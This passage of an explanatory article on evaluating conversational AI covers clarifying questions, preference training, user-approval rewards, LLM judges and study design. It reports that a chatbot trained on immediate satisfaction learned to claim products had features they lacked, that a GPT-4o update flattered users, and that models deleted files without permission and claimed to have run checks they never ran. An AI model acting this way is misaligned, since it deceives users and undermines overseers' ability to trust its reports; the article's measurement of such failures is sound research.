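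The researchers then tested models that others had trained from Llama 7B on human feedback, with either DPO or PPO, which uses a separate reward model. Each cell in the table gives the share of turns containing the act, then kappa.

| Model | Follow-up | Acknowledgment | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0%, 0.18 | 12.1%, 0.27 | 0.5%, 0.12 |
| Mistral, then DPO (AI preferences) | 16.0%, 0.15 | 19.1%, 0.19 | 0.9%, 0.10 |
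| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2%, 0.19 | 16.7%, 0.29 | 2.2%, 0.14 |
| Llama, then DPO (human preferences) | 11.2%, 0.12 | 16.1%, 0.18 | 2.1%, 0.05 |
| Llama, then PPO (human preferences) | 12.1%, 0.13 | 14.1%, 0.20 | 2.6%, 0.07 |

Preference training lowered kappa in all nine comparisons, but the act became more common in three of them. A developer who only counted acts would have mistaken those three for improvements. Several of the drops are small, and those for Mistral are within the margins of error, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure.

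One possible reason is that questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies in UltraFeedback and 18.35% of the rejected ones. A language model produced these preferences, so they don't show that people dislike questions. The count also treats "Is there anything else?" and a useful clarifying question alike, and the rejected replies may have been worse in other ways. The Llama results are better evidence about human feedback, but Shaikh and colleagues did not count the questions in that data.

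Current models may still tend to answer without asking for missing information. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on real requests that lacked important information. The models asked a question in fewer than 11% of cases. The researchers partly blame training that rewards direct answers, though they did not test that explanation on these models.

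### Training on users' approval

Meta tried training a chatbot on its users' approval, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The measure of approval was the Love reaction, a heart that people can attach to a chatbot's message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not directly trained to earn them. The correlation between predicted and actual hearts was 0.95.

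They then trained a Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and compared three versions in a live test.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | -4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | -16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive one, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in several turns in a row while the person was still chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question. This drop was unintended, though some of the lost questions were probably just "How can I help you further?"

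The reward model had still predicted correctly that hearts would increase, but hearts had become easier to get without a better conversation. The gain was also small in absolute terms, since 28% more hearts means about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training on satisfaction affected users' actual gains. Its chatbot advised shoppers who needed a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K television. Only the chatbot could see the details of the three products on offer. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing and -1 for buying a product without the feature. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid.

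A language model played the shoppers during training. One version of the chatbot learned from judgments that the simulated shopper made as soon as each conversation ended. Satisfaction rose, but the shoppers' scores fell, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The other version learned from judgments that the simulated shopper made after finding out whether the purchase met its needs. Two hundred people then each tried one of the two versions.

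| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on later judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the purchase | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat could not have revealed the difference between these two chatbots. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with how well the purchase turned out for users of the second chatbot, but not for users of the first. This is direct evidence that when a model is trained to raise its ratings, those ratings can be a poor guide to outcomes. However, the setting made deception unusually easy because shoppers had no other way to check what the chatbot told them.

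OpenAI found a similar problem in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew for sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Before release, the company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

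Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it decided that users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease. By Sunday it could see that the model was flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. It began a full rollback on Monday.

OpenAI says the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI also uses thumbs ratings to judge A/B tests, so the test partly repeated the training signal and was a poor check on it. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since added sycophancy tests and says it will block a release over sycophancy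 concerns even when A/B results look good.

### Asking for more questions

If approval discourages questions, a developer could try to raise the act count directly. Shaikh and colleagues did this by prompting GPT-3.5 rather than training it. They told it to ask clarifying questions, follow up and acknowledge what the person had said, without overdoing it. Follow-ups rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of its turns, well above the human supporters' 27.9%.

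Placement improved for follow-ups, where kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.26, though this is still below the 0.36 between pairs of human professionals. It barely changed for acknowledgments, where kappa rose from 0.03 to 0.05, or for clarifications, where it fell from 0 to -0.02. The paper describes the gain in placement as minimal, which is fair for acknowledgments and clarifications but understates the improvement in follow-ups.

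The reported rates and kappas imply roughly the following for every 100 turns, in which the human supporters asked 28 follow-ups:

| | Model's follow-ups | Where the human also asked | Where the human didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| After the prompt | 42 | 18 | 24 |

The prompted model asked follow-up questions in many more of the places where a supporter had asked one, mostly because it asked more questions overall. The share of its follow-ups that came in such places did not improve.

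Asking a clarifying question every time can make answers worse. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave a small Qwen model questions about financial tables, some of which didn't specify the year. Its answers scored 0.31 out of 1 when it answered directly and 0.18 when it had to ask first. When the prompt let it choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 41% of the clear questions and only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

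A more careful reward gives credit only for questions about missing details. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a judging model compares each question with a checklist of the details that the request lacks. The assistant earns 1 point for a question that covers all of them and 0.8 for one that covers only some, but loses 0.8 for one that covers none. It loses 2 for answering too early. On the last turn, it earns 1 for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 2 if it is still asking. Assistant B could no longer earn points by asking about fonts. But someone has to know which details belong on the checklist, which is easier when researchers have removed them from the request than when the nurse types a few words.

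### Judging a question by what follows it

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) propose delaying the judgment by one exchange, and they call the results double-turn preferences.

Suppose the nurse, a cook and an office manager all type "write me a resume". The model produces three possible first replies: a generic office resume, a question about the job and past work, and a question about fonts. Each person answers both questions, and the model writes a resume from each answer. Each person sees the finished resumes before deciding whether each one is what they needed.

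| First reply | Nurse | Cook | Office manager | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic office resume | No | No | Yes | 1/3 |
| Question about job and past work | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3/3 |
| Question about fonts | No | No | Yes | 1/3 |

The question about the job beats the generic resume, and the pair becomes training data for DPO. The question about fonts ties with the generic resume. Ties count in favor of answering directly, so the model also learns not to ask questions that make no difference.

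In the experiment, Zhang and colleagues used short factual questions and simulated one user for each answer that people had accepted as correct. F1 compares the model's answers with the ones these users expected, and the scores below are F1 times 100.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
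| Always asks, single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Using double-turn preferences to choose questions gave better results than using a reward model trained on single replies, but the preferences were less useful for training the model when to ask. The version that could choose whether to ask scored below all the versions that always asked. With Llama 2, its choices matched people's labels of questions as ambiguous or clear 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

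Asking also helped on questions with only one accepted answer, where there was nothing to clarify. Llama 2 scored 38.3 on these when it always asked and 25.4 when it answered directly. The simulated user, which had the correct answer, was probably giving it away. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but other replies could still narrow the possibilities. Someone who asks a factual question usually can't offer such hints, so these results probably exaggerate the benefit of asking. A resume is a fairer test of the method because the nurse does know their own work history.

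*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each possible reply by simulating the next few turns, with a language model playing the user. The reward adds task success to another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

The Llama model solved 11% of programming problems and 12.5% of mathematics problems when prompted to ask questions, and the trained version solved 13% and 16.5%. The researchers' headline gain of 18.5% looks larger because it averages relative improvements. They also report that interactivity rose by 46.3%, but the training had rewarded interactivity.

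In a user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. People using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original model and finished 10.4% faster. People using the model that was simply instructed to ask questions took the longest, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". Training therefore worked better than the instruction. However, only the participants themselves rated the quality of their documents.

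CollabLLM still asked clarifying questions too often. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 16% and 10% for the original model.

The method that Li and colleagues developed for the financial questions measures more directly what a question contributed. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

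gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it).

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply were about fonts, the gain would be near zero. The training also adds 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, and deducts 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

After this training, the model scored 0.80, up from 0.58 with fine-tuning alone. It asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in this collection were ambiguous, so out of every 100, it would ask for clarification on about 14 that needed it and 22 that didn't.

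*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* reports a method that avoids this. Its reward combines the number of missing details a question uncovers with the quality of the later answers it makes possible. The trained model obtained missing information for over 88% of vague requests without asking too much about complete ones. The researchers made the vague requests by deleting details from complete ones, so the simulated user had a ready answer to every good question. Real users may not have decided yet. The nurse, for example, might want to see a draft before choosing between a primary school and a college.

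Rewarding only the final answer also causes problems. A model can ask a good question and then make poor use of the reply, and this reward would penalize the good question along with the bad answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after clarification as the main remaining weakness. Rewarding only success also ignores the user's effort. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), Llama 4 Scout identified what users wanted reasonably often but did much worse once the score penalized its questions.

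Developers could have a language model judge the whole conversation instead, but such judgments are less reliable than those of single turns. In *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which studied conversations that mixed text and images, AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less on whole conversations.

Real users could replace both the simulated user and the AI judge, but Zheng and colleagues found that people accept more of an assistant's faulty answers after answering its questions. Training on the nurse's approval of the finished resume might therefore reward questions partly because they make the nurse check less. Scoring the resume against the nurse's real work history would avoid that.

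## Joining acts, judgments and outcomes in one evaluation

An evaluator who has a labelled transcript, the nurse's opinion and a check of the finished resume still has to decide how much weight to give each. Builders of spoken dialogue systems, which answered questions such as when the next train leaves, had the same problem in the 1990s. In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed using users' satisfaction to set the weights.

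### Task success minus costs

Walker and colleagues assumed that users are satisfied when a system completes the task at little cost. To measure success, the evaluator compares the details exchanged in the conversation with a key. For a train enquiry, the key includes the two cities and the departure time. The comparison gives a kappa, so a system gets no credit for details it could have got right by chance. The costs are measures such as the number of turns or repairs. The formula is

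performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(cost₁) + w₂ × N(cost₂) + …].

N converts each measure into standard deviations above or below its average, which puts turns and repairs on the same scale. The weights α, w₁ and w₂ come from a regression, which finds the combination of success, turns and repairs that best predicts users' answers to a satisfaction questionnaire.

Suppose the regression gives weights of 0.5 for success, 0.1 for turns and 0.3 for repairs, and two assistants have these averages:

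| Measure | Average of all conversations (standard deviation) | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success (κ) | 0.70 (0.20) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Turns | 10 (4) | 8 | 12 |
| Repairs | 2 (2) | 4 | 1 |

A's performance is 0.5 × (−0.5) − 0.1 × (−0.5) − 0.3 × 1 = −0.50. B's is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.35. B scores higher although its conversations are longer. A clarifying question and its answer add two turns, which lowers the score by 0.05, but a rise of 0.02 in κ offsets this. The method's main advantage is that the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance how many extra turns a better result is worth.

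But weights fitted to satisfaction ratings have the same faults as the ratings. People in the sycophancy experiments gave higher ratings to replies that approved of their conduct, so if an evaluator added a count of approving replies to the formula, the regression would probably give it a positive weight. An evaluator could avoid this by fitting the weights to a later outcome instead, such as whether a recruiter accepts the resume.

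The weights would still be correlations. A weight of 0.3 for repairs doesn't mean that preventing repairs would raise satisfaction by that much, because a hard request can cause both the repairs and the disappointment. The weights may also change with the users or tasks.

### Scoring each turn and the whole conversation

*TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scores single turns and whole conversations separately. It evaluates assistants that use a database to do defined jobs, such as booking a restaurant. A language model, GPT-4o by default, uses the conversation so far and the database results to rate each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it fits the conversation, agrees with the database and follows the rules for the job. GPT-4o also compares whole conversations by two assistants and picks the better one or declares a tie. Elo ratings summarise these comparisons.

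The turn scores measure quality instead of counting acts, but the instructions for human raters cover when an assistant should ask a question. It should ask for more details if more than ten database entries match the request. If fewer match, it should usually list them.

Acikgoz and colleagues give two examples of errors that TD-Eval marked down but the usual automatic measures missed. In the first, an assistant recommended a restaurant although the database had returned no match. Later turns corrected the error, and both standard measures of task completion gave the conversation a perfect score. In the second, an assistant claimed that a shop had 12 T-shirts when it had 10. The automatic check counted the answer as correct because it only searched the assistant's text for the right number.

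The restaurant example is the better argument for scoring turns, because a check of the final booking can't detect an error that the assistant has already corrected. It is less clear whether the error mattered, since the user apparently got a suitable restaurant. The T-shirt example mainly shows that searching for a number is a crude test. A person reading the whole conversation could have noticed the mistake without scoring each turn. Acikgoz and colleagues don't estimate how often the standard measures miss such errors.

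TD-Eval compared its scores and those of the standard measures with people's ratings of 90 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its whole-conversation scores agreed with people's at 0.57, and the standard measures at 0.41. People had agreed with one another at 0.56 on an earlier set of five conversations, but nearly 90% of those ratings were 4 or 5. If ratings are that high, a judge that rarely gives a low score can agree well with people and still miss most of the bad turns.

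Turn scores and whole-conversation comparisons rank some assistants differently. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher average turn score than GPT-4o (4.39 against 4.20) but a lower rating in the whole-conversation comparisons (961 against 1,107), where GPT-4o-mini also overtook it. The two GPT models may recover better from their mistakes, which turn scores would not show. Alternatively, GPT-4o, which was the judge, may have preferred conversations by itself and its smaller relative. Acikgoz and colleagues found that three different judges gave similar turn scores, but that doesn't rule out a bias in the direct comparisons. They also cite Mistral-Large's second place as a sign that it recovers from errors, although it is fourth on their leaderboard.

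### Arena's move beyond votes

On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Mode, in which people give an AI agent a longer job, such as building a website or analysing a spreadsheet. Instead of asking for a vote between two answers, Arena assigns one model to each session at random and observes what happens. It started with five signals:

- whether the user approves or disapproves of the result with a button;
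- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints;
- whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user corrects it, which Arena calls steerability;
- how quickly the agent recovers from a failed computer command;
- whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

The first signal is an end-to-end judgment. The second and third come from dialogue acts by the user, and a correction counts as a repair. The last two come from the computer and don't depend on anyone's opinion. For each signal, Arena estimates a model's effect as its average result minus the average over all models. If users approved 62% of one model's tasks and 55% of tasks overall, that model's effect would be +7 points.

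Random assignment improves on comparing ordinary chat logs because people can't take their hardest tasks to the model they trust most. But a session can contain several tasks, and someone who gets a good result on the first may ask for something harder next. A better model could therefore still get harder tasks, as in Li's email example.

Another problem with steerability is that, although Arena randomises the model, a session counts only if the user makes a correction, and better models need fewer corrections. Suppose two models each get 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, and users correct every mistake. Both models fix 90% of their mistakes on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones.

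| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on easy tasks | 40 | 10 |
| Mistakes on hard tasks | 60 | 50 |
| Mistakes fixed after a correction | 60 of 100 | 29 of 60 |
| Steerability | 60% | 48% |
| Mistakes left at the end | 40 | 31 |

The newer model makes fewer mistakes and is just as good at fixing each kind, but it gets a lower score because most of its remaining mistakes are hard to fix. An evaluator could avoid this by counting the mistakes left at the end of all tasks, or by planting the same mistake in every model's work and then correcting it.

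In November, Arena reduced the list to four signals (task completion, praise against complaints, steerability and reliability with computer commands) and combined them in one index. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. On task completion alone, Fable was only 4 points ahead of Opus, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat both. Most of Fable's lead over Opus must come from the other three signals. A company that cares only about finished work would find Arena's separate rankings more useful than the index.

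User approval can't reveal a problem that the user doesn't know about. If an agent says it has tested a program, the user may click "approve" without checking. Arena's Alignment Index, published on 8 October, labels three kinds of behaviour, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the last two as crediting statements or facts to the wrong source and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

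The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions with real users. According to Arena (2026), newer generations score better, but even leading models have deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran. In the preliminary ranking described by IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. A Fable model led the coding ranking about six weeks later. The two rankings may cover different versions of Fable, but a model can please its users and finish their work without being the most honest about that work.

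凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) describes a safety ranking that Arena published on 3 December. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times on 15 open-weight models, with no users taking part and no internet access. Other models graded the results. On average, the tested models complied in about 15% of runs. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing. An evaluator who read only the final message would have counted these as clean refusals.

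### Language models as judges

Evaluations of a million sessions depend on LLM judges, language models that label or score conversations, because nobody can read that many. A judge that labels acts has to find rare failures as well as agree with people overall. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 models in 904 scenarios and uses an AI judge to score 37 kinds of behaviour. On the related *Alignment Leaderboard*, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 50 people, but its F1 was only 0.33 on the rarer criteria that mark a failure. Such a judge may rank models sensibly and still be poor at finding the conversations in which something went wrong.

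Measuring how well a judge finds rare failures takes a lot of reading. If the judge finds 80% of failures, an evaluator needs roughly 60 real failures to estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points. If 3% of turns contain a failure, people have to read about 2,000 randomly chosen turns to find that many. Reading only the turns that the judge flagged is quicker, but it can't reveal the failures that the judge missed.

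The judge also has to be equally accurate for all the systems compared. Suppose two assistants each write 30 faulty resumes out of 100. The first answers at once, while the second asks questions first and so has longer conversations. If the judge detects 80% of the faulty resumes after short conversations but 65% after long ones, it will report 24 for the first assistant and about 20 for the second. The second assistant then seems better only because its conversations are harder to judge.

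The best-known bias in LLM judges' preferences is towards their own writing. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses. If people chose a model's answers in 40 of 100 comparisons, the same model would choose them in about 68.

Some of this preference could be deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that strong models may favour their own answers because those answers are better, and that the subjective tasks in earlier studies made this hard to check. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) also warns against assuming that people and models use a rating scale in the same way. Arena's comparison with human choices partly addresses the problem, because better answers should win more human votes too, but it can't rule out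 that the judges detect errors that people overlook. On questions with known answers, an evaluator can check whether a judge favours its own wrong answers. On other questions, a judge unrelated to any of the competitors is safer.

Arena also publishes AutoEval scores, which since 30 July 2026 have provided immediate ratings for use until enough human votes arrive (Arena, 2026). The scores come from reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences. Arena can easily validate them by comparing each early score with the later votes. The comparison should use assistant models released after the reward models were trained, since a new assistant may write in a style absent from the training data. Even perfect agreement would show only that the reward models predict votes. Their scores would still reproduce the weaknesses of those votes, including the early vote against an assistant that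 asks questions first.

### Language models as users

A simulated user saves even more time than an LLM judge, but its errors are harder to see because they change the conversation. In the earlier comparisons, simulated users volunteered more information than real people and objected less. Some also started acting as the assistant.

An evaluator should therefore run the same tasks with real people and compare what the users do: how much they put in the first message, how often they answer a question, correct a mistake or give up. Matching the overall success rate isn't enough. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether clarifying questions help, and gets these success rates:

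| Who plays the user | No questions | Two questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| A simulated user with too much knowledge | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| A simulated user that gives every detail at once | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The last simulated user is closer to real people in overall success, but it would lead the evaluator to conclude wrongly that questions are useless. The other succeeds too often but leads to the right conclusion about questions. The most important test is therefore whether a simulated user reproduces a difference between assistants that researchers have already found with real people. A simulated user that passes this test for questions about resumes may still fail it for flattery or medical advice.

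In *TD-Eval*, GPT-4o simulated the users, judged the conversations and was one of the systems being compared. The human raters provided a check on the judge, but they read conversations with simulated users, so their ratings couldn't show how real customers would have behaved. Simulated users are most useful for finding obvious faults and narrowing down the versions to test, but the final comparison should use real users.

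### One study with all three measurements

Zheng and colleagues showed how to randomise a clarifying question, but only for imaginary decisions. A fuller study could recruit people who are about to apply for a job, such as the nurse, and work as follows:

1. Before the conversation, each person supplies a work history and the advertisement for the job. The assistant doesn't see either.
2. The person asks for a resume. A computer decides at random whether the assistant writes one at once (the direct group) or first asks two questions about missing details (the question group). The model and page layout are the same for both.
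3. Labellers read each conversation up to the assistant's first reply. They record whether it contains a clarifying question and whether the question concerns something important. Only then do they read on and record whether the user answered and whether the resume reflects the answer.
4. The person rates the assistant once the resume is finished.
5. A recruiter who hasn't seen the conversation compares the resume with the work history and the advertisement, and decides whether it is ready to send. Eight weeks later, the person reports whether the application led to an interview.

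The labellers have to judge the question before they see the reply, because a helpful reply would make almost any question look good.

Separate volunteers from the same pool would use the two unlabeled versions side by side, voting once after the first replies and again after both resumes are finished. People in the main trial shouldn't do this, because anyone who has seen the assistant's questions could give the same details to the version that doesn't ask.

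| Comparison | What it answers |
|---|---|
| Resumes ready to send, question group against direct group | Do the questions lead to better resumes? |
| Interviews, question group against direct group | Do they help people get interviews? |
| Ratings, question group against direct group | Do users like the assistant more? |
| First vote against second vote | Does an early vote penalise asking? |
| Winner of each vote against the group with better resumes | Would votes have picked the more helpful version? |
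| Good questions against poor ones within the question group | Which questions go along with better resumes? |

All of these comparisons except the last are fair, because either chance decided who was in each group or everyone saw both versions. In the last, good questions weren't assigned at random. The assistant may ask better questions when the request is clearer, and clear requests lead to better resumes anyway. To find out whether the quality of the questions matters, the researchers would need another randomly assigned group in which the assistant asks poor questions, such as ones about fonts and paper size.

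Comparing only the people who answered the questions with the direct group would be just as misleading. Suppose the questions make no difference. In both groups, 60% of people are careful and get a usable resume 60% of the time, and 40% are in a hurry and get one 35% of the time, so each group has a success rate of 50%. If only the careful people answer the questions, their 60% success rate will make the questions appear to raise success by 10 percentage points.

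凤凰网 reports that in Arena's safety ranking, models complied with a dangerous request in 26.9% of the runs that they began by using a tool and 2.1% of those that they began with a written reply. A model that has already recognised a request as dangerous is probably more likely to start with a written refusal, so the difference doesn't show that writing first makes models safer. A developer could test this by making the models write first in a random half of the runs.

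The study could also include a group that fills in a short form with the same details before the assistant starts. If this group's resumes were as good as the question group's, the benefit would come from the information and not from being asked for it in conversation. If this group also accepted fewer errors, a form would be the better design.

### How many people the study needs

For a test with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is about

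7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups. If questions raise the share of resumes that are ready to send from 50% to 55%, this is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people in each group. The other measurements need quite different numbers:

| Measurement | Effect to detect | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | 0.2 standard deviations | about 390 per group |
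| Resume ready to send | 50% to 60% | about 390 per group |
| Resume ready to send | 50% to 55% | about 1,560 per group |
| Invitation to an interview | 10% to 12% | about 3,840 per group |
| Side-by-side vote | 55 to 45 | about 785 decisive votes |

A study with 400 people per group could therefore find that users like the questions but miss a real improvement that the questions make to resumes. The researchers would then be wrong to conclude that the questions only please people.

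Detecting the five-point improvement requires about 3,120 people across the two groups, or 3,900 if a fifth of them drop out. At the $5 that Chang and colleagues paid each participant, 3,900 people would cost $19,500, before the recruiters' fees and the cost of the separate voters. Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises if different kinds of people drop out of each group, as may happen when impatient users leave at the first question.

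The act labels show whether the assistant followed its instructions. If it asks questions in 80% of conversations in the question group and 10% in the direct group, the rates differ by only 70 percentage points. A real benefit of 5 points from asking then shows up as a 3.5-point difference between the groups, and the study needs about twice as many people to detect it. The researchers can divide 3.5 by 0.7 to recover the 5 points, provided that the instruction to ask affects resumes only through the questions. Without the labels, they might conclude that asking doesn't help when the assistant had often failed to follow its instructions.

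Interviews matter most to the nurse, but detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take nearly 7,700 people even if nobody dropped out. The recruiter's check is a more realistic main outcome for a study of this size. The researchers should still record who gets interviews, because several such studies together could show whether resumes that recruiters approve of lead to more interviews.
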